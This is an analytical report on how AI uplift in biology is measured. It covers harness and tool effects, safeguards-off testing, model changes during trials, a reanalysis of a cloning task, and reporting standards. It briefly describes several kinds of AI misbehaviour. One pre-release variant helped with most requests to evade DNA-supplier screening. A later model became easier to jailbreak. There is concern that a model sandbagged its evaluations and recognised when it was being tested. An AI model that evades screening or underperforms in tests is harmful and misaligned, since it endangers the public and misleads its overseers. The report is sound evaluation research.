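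OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why the harness matters so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra confirm that such settings can have a large effect.

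OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, nevertheless puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%. A footnote discloses that Astra used a harness with two changed settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that it had repeated the comparison itself. Comparing these two scores is the same mistake as comparing 40 with 80 in the invented example. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement. Sol scored 38.3% with the two settings switched on, but on a different set of games, so that score gives only a hint of what Sol would score with those settings on the same games as Astra.

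### Biology agents with and without tools

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers kept the model fixed and changed the biology tools around it. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent for analysing biological data. On questions about biological sequences, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 64.75% alone and 75.00% inside the Bioinfoysis harness. On BixBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5.4 scored about 79% with the full harness and 60% when the researchers removed the harness's basic bioinformatics skills.

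Changing the model can matter much less than that. On the same benchmark, OpenAI measured 73.2% for GPT-5.4 and 75.1% for the first GPT-Rosalind, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. The Bioinfoysis score comes from a separate test, so small differences between it and OpenAI's scores mean little. Still, an ordinary model in an outsider's harness seems to have done about as well as a specialist model that OpenAI offers only to approved customers.

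*HeurekaBench* (2026) gives a small example of how the effect of a tool setting can depend on the model. Its researchers tested Biomni, a biology agent, with and without the step in which it selects suitable tools before planning, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Without the step, the average fell from 2.15 to 1.56 when Biomni ran on GPT-OSS-120B, but only from 1.92 to 1.80 when it ran on Qwen3-235B. GPT-OSS-120B therefore scored higher than Qwen3-235B with the step and lower without it. This reversal could be chance, because the test had only 12 questions and the smaller drop is about the size of the variation between repeated runs.

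*ToolUniverse* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a large collection of scientific tools. Its makers ran identical agents with and without the tools, in both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found that the tools substantially improved accuracy.

These results show that tools can change what a model achieves in biology, but they don't measure how tools change uplift. The tests involve no human participants, and a control arm with internet access could use many of the same public databases. Harness makers also have the same reason as model makers to publish favourable results. Research on dangerous uses is at an earlier stage. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) notes that risk assessments have mostly tested language models and biological design tools separately, and *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) finds that existing tests don't measure how much such tools increase a model's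 dangerous abilities.

The benefit of a tool can also shrink as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that these models can design proteins using only reasoning and general-purpose code, and that an internal model matched or beat specialist models on many design tasks. Specialist models still helped to supply sequences and select candidates for laboratory tests. In the invented example, tools helped the new model more than the old one, but in protein design they may help newer models less. A company therefore can't measure the effect of tools once and add the same number of points to every later model's score.

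### Testing without safeguards

Developers use at least two layers of safeguards. They train models to refuse some requests, and they filter inputs and outputs with classifiers. "Without safeguards" can mean that a tester removed either layer or both. A model without classifiers, like those Hong and colleagues used, may still refuse requests because of its training. OpenAI also ran its safety benchmarks for Astra without the outer safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour.

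A comparison of two OpenAI products suggests how much of a model's knowledge refusals can hide. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released to approved organisations in October 2026, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but answers more of the biology questions that could serve either research or harm. According to Infobae's report on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons and answered 78.3% correctly. Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. The gap in refusals, about 20 points, is larger than the 15-point gap in correct answers, so refusals alone could account for Astra's lower score.

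How OpenAI counted refusals also decided whether GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the company's indicative 80% mark for High capability on this test. The model scored 78.3%, or 85.0% when every refusal was counted as a correct answer. OpenAI calculates the second score on the assumption that safety training may be hiding what the model knows.

Refusals would usually lower the uplift a trial measures, and they can make groups harder to compare, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-4 study. But the effect is small if safeguards rarely block anything, and Zhang and colleagues found large uplift with safeguards on.

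A safeguards-off trial helps show what might happen if an attacker got past the safeguards or stole the model. It overstates what an ordinary user can get today, but its result is not an upper limit. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI models without their public guardrails against cyberattacks, it described the results as minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Better tools or more skilled prompting might have produced stronger results.

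### Interfaces and users at the laboratory bench

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its full ability, through prompting, tools or user training. Researchers do this work in a benchmark, but participants do much of it in an uplift trial, so the result depends on both what the model can do and how well people use it. METR's researcher on the Active Site trial thinks such trials may underestimate real-world capability because many participants are slow to learn to use AI well.

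The Los Alamos researchers first tried a voice-and-video version of ChatGPT. They had expected untrained people to prefer spoken and visual instructions, but the volunteers were distracted and generally went back to the text. The model also struggled to explain the equipment. It often told people to press a red button on machines that had none, which the researchers called the "red-button" problem.

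Switching to text with OpenAI's o1 model and its "deep research" mode seemed to solve both problems, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. A smaller problem replaced them, as o1's answers were often so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down. The researchers had changed the interface and the model together, so they couldn't tell which change had stopped the invented buttons. Experts could also help stuck participants write another prompt, so the pilot tested ChatGPT with occasional support from a skilled user.

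Both arms took Active Site's four-hour class, which covered prompting, image tools and ways to deal with a model's false statements. The examples were only loosely related to biology, and none came from the trial's tasks. Training both arms was sensible, because training only the AI arm would have given it an extra lesson as well as a model. But only the AI arm could then practise what it had learned, so Hong and colleagues describe what they tested as access to AI together with AI training.

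Hong and colleagues suspect that four hours of training was too little, and suggest stronger and more frequent training. Their data offer limited support for this. Participants' previous experience with AI made no significant difference to how much it helped them with cell culture, the only task with enough successes for such an analysis. More training might still have helped with cloning, where the models made many mistakes. A specialist tool might also have helped, and they mention Biomni Lab, a newer biology system that makes significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis.

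For these reasons, they warn against applying their result to models with added software and tools, such as easier interfaces or links to laboratory automation. Developers have begun to test some of these combinations. The GPT-6.2 system card includes an outside evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). This evaluation tests the model in a simulation, so it cannot replace a trial in which novices use such a system at the bench.

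### Which question each set-up answers

Tests that use a developer's private tools and settings may overstate what the public can do today. The public can't simply switch off the classifiers, and most people don't have a specialist model or an unusually large compute budget. Even ordinary tests can differ from the product. OpenAI cautions that Astra's output in its evaluations may differ slightly from ChatGPT's, because the system prompts and available tools are not the same.

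A trial that uses a plain chat interface may instead understate what people can do a few months after release. METR's researcher expects outsiders to need that long to build tools and techniques around a new model. Some tools are available sooner. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind for approved customers, it also published a free plugin that connects its standard models to more than 50 biology databases and tools. Most novices would probably never install such software or use it well, but one skilled programmer could make it usable for many of them. The average novice's technical ability today is therefore a poor guide to the eventual risk.

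When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, underestimating what it can do seems the more serious error, because the model will remain in use while outsiders improve the tools around it. A trial with the public product is better evidence of what ordinary people can already do than a trial with the developer's strongest setup. This difference in purpose also explains why ARC Prize decided to keep publishing results from both harnesses.

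| Set-up | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Public product, safeguards on, ordinary users | What can people do with this product today? |
| Safeguards off, best available tools, trained users | How much could the model help a capable user who got past the safeguards? |
| The same plain interface for every model | How do the models compare under equal conditions? |
| Each model in its maker's own harness | How well does each complete system work? |
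| One model with and without tools | How much do the tools add to this model? |

The published biology trials do not fit neatly into any of these rows. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial combined a safeguards-off model with untrained users. Its ratio of 2.53 is therefore too high an estimate of the uplift from the public product, if the product's safeguards worked, and possibly too low an estimate of the uplift for a well-trained user. OpenAI's GPT-4 study and the Active Site trial also mixed settings that probably raised the measured uplift with others that lowered it, and nobody can tell which had the larger effect without further trial arms.

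## How quickly a result stops describing the model in use

Even if researchers choose sensible tools and safeguards for a trial, the model and its settings keep changing. An uplift trial measures the effect of a particular model state, meaning the exact weights, settings and safeguards in force while participants worked. The developer may alter that state during the trial, release a version that differs from the tested one, or bring out a better model before the researchers publish. All three problems can affect the same trial.

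### When the model changes during the trial

The Active Site trial began on 26 June 2025. The AI arm could initially use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. Hong and colleagues added new models from the same companies during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, which the researchers record as days 28 and 35. These appear to be session days, since 7 August was the 43rd calendar day. Participants could therefore use GPT-5 in at most 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 in at most 5.

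The new models could not affect every task equally, because Hong and colleagues opened the tasks at different times and participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. Anyone who finished cell culture in the first few weeks did so without GPT-5, which was probably available for more of the virus production attempts. The success rate for each task therefore reflects a different mix of models.

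Adding models did not make the comparison between the arms unfair. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience of uplift trials, explain that a trial can remain internally valid if a change reaches the whole AI arm at once. But the trial then estimates the effect of access to a changing set of models over a particular period, not the effect of any single model. A change that reaches only some participants is worse, because people in the same arm then receive different treatments. Hong and colleagues avoided this by assigning everyone in a single batch and running all the sessions over the same eight weeks. In Zhang and colleagues' desk study, anyone who finished before Claude Opus 4 came out had no chance to use it.

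The average can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of a control arm succeeds at a task. The models available at the start would raise this to 12% (a ratio of 1.2), and a model added later would raise it to 30% (a ratio of 3). If two-thirds of the AI arm make their decisive attempt with the early models and a third with the later one, 18% succeed, a ratio of 1.8. That is 50% above the true ratio for the early models and 40% below the true ratio for the later one.

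Splitting the data at the date of the change would not isolate GPT-5's effect. People still attempting a task after that date are mostly those who failed at it earlier, and they have had more weeks of practice. Comparing them with the control arm over the same weeks would account for practice but introduce another bias. If the early models had already helped some weaker participants finish, the people left in the AI arm would no longer resemble those left in the control arm. To estimate GPT-5's effect separately, Hong and colleagues would have had to randomize who could use it.

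Changing models partway through the trial probably distorted Active Site's main result only slightly, because participants had to complete three tasks to count as a success and had GPT-5 for less than a third of the sessions. Keeping the original models throughout would have made the result easier to interpret, but by August participants would have been using older models than the general public was using.

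### Changes that nobody announces

Hong and colleagues knew when their participants got new models, but developers can also change a model, its filters or its tools without announcing it or renaming the model. Paskov and colleagues identify nine challenges, and this instability is the only one they class as specific to language models, with little precedent in trials of other things.

One interviewee, who was working on a cybersecurity study, said that when the team began designing its experiment, the public models could run code and install software tools. Later, the team saw many more refusals from what was nominally the same model, and it no longer had access to the earlier snapshot. The interviewee said that a team that missed such an update during a three-month study would be "comparing apples and oranges".

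This is one person's account, and the interviewee inferred the update from the model's behaviour. Refusals can also vary by chance. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher complains that Claude's sensitivity to biology questions fluctuated even within a single release. In one week, Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. An outsider usually cannot tell whether such a difference comes from an update, a filter's reaction to particular words, or randomness in how models produce text. The people running a trial need to know which it was, because randomness affects all participants alike, while an update affects only those who work after it.

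Short trials are less likely to be affected by unannounced changes to the model. A developer can prevent such changes entirely by holding its own model fixed, but an outside team using the public product cannot. As a result, the researchers running the most independent trials often know the least about what their participants used.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

A developer that tests a model before release may have to test an unfinished version, which is why Anthropic's trials of Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview used earlier snapshots. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows unusually clearly how much can change in the last few weeks before release. The assessment involved no novices and so was not an uplift trial, but an uplift trial in the same weeks would have faced the same changes.

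SecureBio received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated configurations that were candidates for launch. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

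All the variants that SecureBio tested had the same underlying checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, but their safeguards differed. The production variants had both trained refusals and classifiers. In other variants, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers. A "railfree" variant, which OpenAI did not release, had neither safeguard.

The differences were largest on a test of whether a model will help someone evade the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

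| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Neither layer of safeguards | 0% |
| Full production safeguards, three configurations | 100% |

The first result surprised SecureBio, because earlier models with their classifiers off had refused every request on this test. In some cases, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous item in the request with a harmless one and then helped. SecureBio considered this safer than full compliance, but warned that the help could still apply to the dangerous item. After reading the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied the updated version, which refused every request.

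This would have made no difference to an ordinary user, because the classifiers blocked every such request throughout the assessment. It matters for someone who gets past the classifiers, or for an approved customer who has them switched off. A trial meant to estimate the risk from these users could have measured a large uplift with the first version and none with the second, even though the two had identical weights and came within about two weeks of each other.

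By contrast, the model's measured knowledge hardly depended on the variant. On a test of virology troubleshooting, four variants scored between about 59% and 62%, while the expert baseline was 21.6%. These scores leave out questions the model refused, so they indicate what the model knows when it answers. That knowledge probably carries over from a pre-release variant to the released model if the weights stay the same. A measurement of how much help people get is much less likely to carry over.

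Findings other than SecureBio's also prompted late changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the company adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests after finding that the model had become easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its rules). Such changes make early results out of date because they fix problems in the model. By the time SecureBio published its 2.1% figure on 2 December, OpenAI had already fixed the problem, partly because SecureBio had found it.

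The dates also show why a rigorous human trial is difficult to complete before release. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the model was released 22 days after access began. Active Site's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. A comparable trial of GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to start with a much earlier version or finish after the model's release.

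### When newer models arrive before the paper

The last session of the Active Site trial took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index of model capability. If the best model on that index typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks (49 days), the leader would change three or four times in 180 days. The first session, when participants were using the oldest models in the trial, was 237 days before the paper's date, long enough for nearly five changes.

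Preparation adds to the delay, but it does not make the tested models older, because researchers can choose them at the last moment. METR (2026) reports that the trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work. The researchers had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. METR's researcher thinks later trials can be faster and just as rigorous, now that teams have learned how to run them.

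A new leading model does not by itself make an earlier result obsolete. It may be only slightly better than the old leader, and its advantage may have nothing to do with biology. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined which biology questions still separate newer models from older ones, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Many of the tasks no longer provided useful information, and the recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks.

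The results for different tasks in an uplift trial probably go out of date at different speeds. If the old models already handled a task well, a new model can't improve much on their advice. The models in the Active Site trial often gave wrong advice about cloning, so the result for that task is more likely to change than the result for pipetting, where about four-fifths of participants in both arms succeeded.

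Outsiders may be unable to rerun a trial to check whether its result still applies, because developers retire models. Once a company withdraws a model that runs only on its own servers, nobody outside the company can repeat the original experiment. Researchers could still test a newer model on new participants and compare the result with the published one, but the participants, their skill with AI and the search engines in the control arm would also be different. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that even the same people would probably perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with language models.

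Running the old and new models side by side would avoid this, since researchers could randomly assign people to each. This is possible with a retired model only if someone has kept a working copy. Open-weight models avoid that problem because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

Even when the old model is still available, rerunning an uplift trial is expensive because each run needs a new group of participants. Another interviewee contrasted this with benchmarks, which researchers can run again when a reviewer asks about a different model.

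### Why so few people succeeded at cloning

Once a trial's models are out of date, researchers can still use its records to ask whether newer models would make the same mistakes. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, did this with Active Site's records. They read participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the laboratory notebooks.

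They focused on the cloning task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. These choices required only reading and reasoning, so a language model should have been able to help.

Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and in the original analysis Hong and colleagues counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so 44 appeared to have planned properly and then failed at the lab work. That would be strong evidence that novices lack the manual skills, even with a model's advice.

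Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, so they looked at which pieces each person had used in the final attempt. By this measure, 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination and another 4 the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

| Where the 77 people in the AI arm ended up | Original coding | Reanalysis |
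|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Had an unworkable plan | 4 | 31 |
| Had an apparently workable plan but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of 56 people, 12 succeeded (21%), and all 12 were among the 29 who had a workable plan, so the success rate in that group was 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may account for part of the low uplift, which earlier discussions had often attributed to a lack of hands-on skill.

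The reanalysis improves on the original coding because what someone used at the bench is better evidence of their plan than a list of everything they requested. But it doesn't show that better advice would have raised the success rate to 41%, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If the other 31 had received perfect plans and succeeded just as often, about 13 more people would have succeeded, for a total of 25 out of 77, or 32%. This is an optimistic guess, since Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how many of those 31 would have made some other mistake.

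These figures for the AI arm also don't show how much AI helped. The control arm, which had no model, did slightly better at cloning. If control participants chose the wrong pieces just as often, the bad advice may only have failed to correct mistakes that novices make anyway. Applying the same coding to the control arm would help settle this.

Nine days before the reanalysis, SecureBio, the organisation behind it, published Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on novices' lack of laboratory experience. Nelly Mak is an author of both. Prior views can influence which part of a trial people re-examine, and cloning was the task on which the models did worst. But the new coding follows a clear rule and relies on notebooks that participants wrote during the trial, so the shared authorship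 is a weak reason to doubt the numbers.

### Would 2026 models have done better?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. They also found that the mid-2025 models were much worse at handling poorly written questions, a serious weakness when the users are novices. They expect future trials could show greater uplift.

Both findings are plausible, but they concern the models' advice, not what participants would have done with it. The conversations would also have gone differently, because someone who gets a better first answer asks different follow-up questions. Testing a new model on old questions can therefore show that a particular mistake has disappeared, but it cannot replace a trial with new participants.

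Newer models still struggle with harder versions of the task. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can design a complete cloning experiment. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27.0% of the tasks that required it to develop a protocol. It could often simulate the individual steps but failed to combine them into a working plan, for example by overlooking a constraint on the materials. Many of the plans were nearly correct, with errors that an experienced biologist would routinely catch.

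Given ten attempts at each of the 50 protocol tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced at least one valid answer for 36 of them (72%). This is much better than 27%, but a novice would have to recognise a valid answer among ten that look convincing. The benchmark's creators conclude that experts still need to review what the models produce.

These results don't contradict the reanalysis. Hong and colleagues simplified the cloning task for their trial by giving participants a small bank of ready-made pieces that included the right ones. A 2026 model may choose correctly from that bank and still be unable to design a realistic experiment from scratch. So the null result on Active Site's cloning task may be out of date, but the broader conclusion that novices cannot rely on a model to plan complex laboratory work could still be right.

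### Do findings of uplift last longer than null results?

A finding of uplift plausibly still holds as models improve, while a null result may not. Better models should help novices at least as much as the models of 2025 did, and might help even if those did not. If so, a regulator could rely on an old positive result but would need to keep repeating trials that found no uplift.

For a typical laboratory task, Hong and colleagues put the upper limit of the uplift ratio at 2.62. That limit makes their result reassuring, but a better model could exceed it. A trial that finds uplift has a lower limit above 1, and that limit still holds for later models only if their ratios stay above it. Expecting them to do so assumes that models only become more capable, that their safeguards and tools stay the same, and that the original finding was correct. The last assumption is doubtful for some of the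 smallest trials.

#### Does ability only rise?

The assumption about ability mostly holds over several years. SecureBio's results for virology troubleshooting rise steadily from late 2023 to late 2026. It holds less consistently from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and slightly higher on one about human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on highly specialised biology. With all safeguards removed, it scored 69.8% on the test about evading DNA suppliers' checks, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

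These drops are small and could come partly from chance, or from how the model behaves when tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes slight declines on OpenAI's own biology tests for the High threshold and worries about sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. This makes a small drop in scores weaker evidence of a drop in ability, though it does not show that the model held anything back.

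#### Do safeguards stay the same?

The assumption about safeguards is much less reliable, because developers often tighten them when a model becomes more capable. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test with recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with stricter limits and acknowledges that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted cybersecurity work. A trial with ordinary users could therefore find less uplift from the more capable model.

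Capability and refusals can also change between versions in biology. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6% on a medicinal chemistry test, compared with 28.9% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Its refusal rate on the weapons-knowledge test was also higher, at 9.4% compared with 1.8%, according to Infobae. On a smaller scale, bede.im describes asking several models the same question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5 answered it, but the newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds.

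That comparison also shows the limits of a developer's safeguards. The open-weight models all answered, and an expert colleague rated the best of them above Opus 5. This was one harmless question with one grader, so it reveals little about which model is better. Still, a user who is refused by one company's model can turn to another, and a company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. If a trial finds uplift from an open-weight model, that help remains available as long as someone keeps a copy, whatever safeguards developers add to later models.

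#### Do tools and the control arm stay the same?

Tools mostly improve over time, which supports the argument, but a developer can also remove or restrict them. For example, a model that had run code for the cybersecurity team interviewed by Paskov and colleagues later began refusing to do so.

The control arm's scores also change over time, which is a more basic difficulty because uplift compares the two arms. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, the control arm averaged 30 points and the AI arm averaged 60, a ratio of 2.0. Suppose that two years later, ordinary search engines give much better AI-written answers, raising the control arm's average to 50, and a better model raises the AI arm's to 75. The ratio has fallen to 1.5, although both groups can now do more harm.

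If researchers keep updating the control arm, each new model may seem to add only a little, while people's total ability rises a great deal. Paskov and colleagues report that an interviewee compared this to the "boiling frog", which supposedly doesn't notice its water slowly heating. OpenAI's threshold for High capability partly avoids this problem by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021, but recruiting people who can work as if it were 2021 gets harder every year.

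#### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest for a specific claim about a specific model. If a trial shows that novices with an open-weight model can complete a task that they could not complete with the internet of 2021, the finding remains true after newer models and better search engines appear. A positive result from a model tested without safeguards also remains relevant to the risk from theft of its weights, even if the public product later refuses every dangerous request.

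When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the uplift measured in a trial can later prove too low or too high, because people may get more help as they learn to use the model, or less as the developer tightens its filters. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often confuse how well people can use a model today with how well they could use it a few years after launch. A null result in the first weeks is poor evidence about those later years, even if the model never changes.

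A null result can also remain useful after newer models are released. If a large trial found that novices gained little from a strong model with its safeguards off and good tools, that would suggest that weaker models released later would also give novices little help. Anthropic uses this reasoning when it assesses some new models by comparing them with older ones. The reasoning holds only if the original trial was precise enough to rule out a dangerous effect, and if the new model's tools are no better and its users no more skilled than those in the trial.

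## What a published report lets an outsider check

Outsiders usually have to learn how a trial was run from the developer's system card or, less often, a research paper. The table lists the details a reader needs to judge a trial and, for each, an error that could go unnoticed if the report omits it.

| Detail | Error that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of use | Participants had a weaker version than the public got, or the model changed partway through |
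| Instructions, search, software tools and compute budget | A poor set-up held the model back, or tools produced a gain that the company credits to the model |
| Safeguards in force and number of refusals | Refusals made a capable model look harmless |
| Time allowed and time used | Participants ran out of time before the AI could make a difference |
| Participants' number, background, recruitment and experience with AI | The "novices" already knew the subject, or could not use a chatbot well |
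| Control arm's resources and checks for cheating | Control participants used AI, which shrank the difference between the arms |
| Grading rules, graders' qualifications and blinding | Graders rewarded length, or knew who had used AI |
| Dropouts and exclusions, with reasons | Analysts removed people whose scores did not fit |
| Average for each arm and 95% interval | Chance produced the difference, or concealed one |
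| Pass mark, the reason for it and the date it was set | The company chose the mark after seeing the scores |
| Other trials of the same model | The company published the most convenient of several results |

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) asks evaluators to report many of the same details, as well as any ties to the developer. It recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation.

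Excluding a few participants can greatly change the result of a small trial. In the invented trial with ten people per arm, the control arm averages 30 and the AI arm averages 60, a ratio of 2.0. Suppose the analysts drop a control participant who scored 57, because they suspect that person used a chatbot. The other nine average 27. The analysts also drop two people in the AI arm who scored 40 each and hardly used the model, and the other eight average 65. The ratio is now 2.4, just below the danger line of 2.5. Each exclusion is defensible, but a reader who sees only the final ratio can't know that three of the twenty participants are missing.

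The date a company set its pass mark matters for a similar reason. If the company reports a ratio of 2.4 and calls anything below 2.5 acceptable, the result is reassuring only if it chose 2.5 before seeing the scores.

### Unpublished trials and missing details

Some trials never produce a public report. The RAND-led interview study by Paskov and colleagues gives an idea of how common this is. They approached 53 people, found through the published literature and through referrals from the people they found there. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two researchers independently sorted the comments in each transcript into themes.

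The interviewees discussed 16 trials, six of them in biology. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Nine trials were public and four were under review. The other three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

Three in 16 is a poor estimate of the share of company trials that stay private, because only one interviewee worked for an AI company. Paskov and colleagues repeatedly tried to reach others, and think the likely reason they had so little success is that company staff face limits on what they can disclose. People who can't discuss their trials probably can't publish them either, so the unpublished share may be higher among developer-run trials. A count of unpublished trials also can't show whether they found more or less uplift than the published ones.

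Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published trial is sound. Suppose a company runs the invented trial five times, with different participants each time and a true ratio of 2.0. Chance alone would typically make the lowest of the five results about 1.6 and the highest about 2.5. If the company published only the lowest, its model would appear much safer than if it published only the highest, and neither report would contain a visible flaw. An outsider could detect the omission only if the company listed every trial it had started.

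Published trials can also be hard to interpret. One interviewee complained that model cards, also called system cards, often leave it unclear what a trial involved, such as whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. This isn't true of every report. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gave both the time limit and the type of task.

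Paskov and colleagues regard poor documentation as a familiar problem that methods from other fields can largely solve, unlike models changing during a trial. One obstacle is that researchers and developers have unequal bargaining power. An interviewee noted that a contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish, but a team that depends on a developer for access may struggle to negotiate one.

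### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests. Its authors include staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford HAI and GovAI, an AI policy research group. The three lead authors each drafted a version, building on a colleague's earlier checklist, then combined the drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a near-final version to score two recent reports, which helped the authors find unclear wording.

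The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that a test is meant to measure
- how the test was built and graded
- how testers brought out the model's ability
- the model's results
- the human or other baseline for comparison
- how the company interpreted the results

A report gets a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For uncertainty, it gets half a point for a labelled interval and a full point if it also gives the number of test runs. The criteria on interpretation, which are more unusual, cover what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion, whether the company registered this in advance, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether any of them disagreed.

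STREAM considers a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company can earn full marks for a clear account of a bad test. The company can also omit hazardous details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent body and that body confirms the relevant facts in the report.

The 28 criteria apply to benchmarks, which is their main limitation for uplift trials. Government guidance has a similar emphasis. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first guidance document from an international network of government institutes. The document covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, setting up models and keeping logs.

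An appendix to STREAM offers provisional advice on human trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that researchers disclose:

- how they designed the task and whether they consulted experts
- what kind of person they wanted to recruit, how they recruited participants, and what backgrounds those participants had
- what effects the trial was too small to detect
- how they prevented cheating and other breaches of the rules
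- what AI training and experience participants had
- which models, safeguards and extra tools participants used

The interviewees mentioned problems that a reader might not think to look for. A company that recruits its own employees may get participants more technically skilled than many attackers. In a shared laboratory, one participant can contaminate equipment and ruin another's samples. Participants may also rely too heavily on the AI and forget that they can search the internet. Many interviewees considered written planning tasks "highly dubious" stand-ins for realistic threats, a criticism that applies to several of Anthropic's trials.

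This advice is less demanding than the main standard because it has no grades or minimum requirements. In the meantime, it refers researchers to medicine's established guidelines, including SPIRIT for trial plans and CONSORT for results.

### How three company reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard, which all three researchers had helped to write. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for spring 2025, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it was. The reports came out before the standard, so a low score doesn't mean a company ignored it.

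At most 23 criteria apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders. At least one report fully met 8 of the 23, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7, which included giving an example question, fully describing how testers brought out the model's ability, and stating which results would have changed the conclusion.

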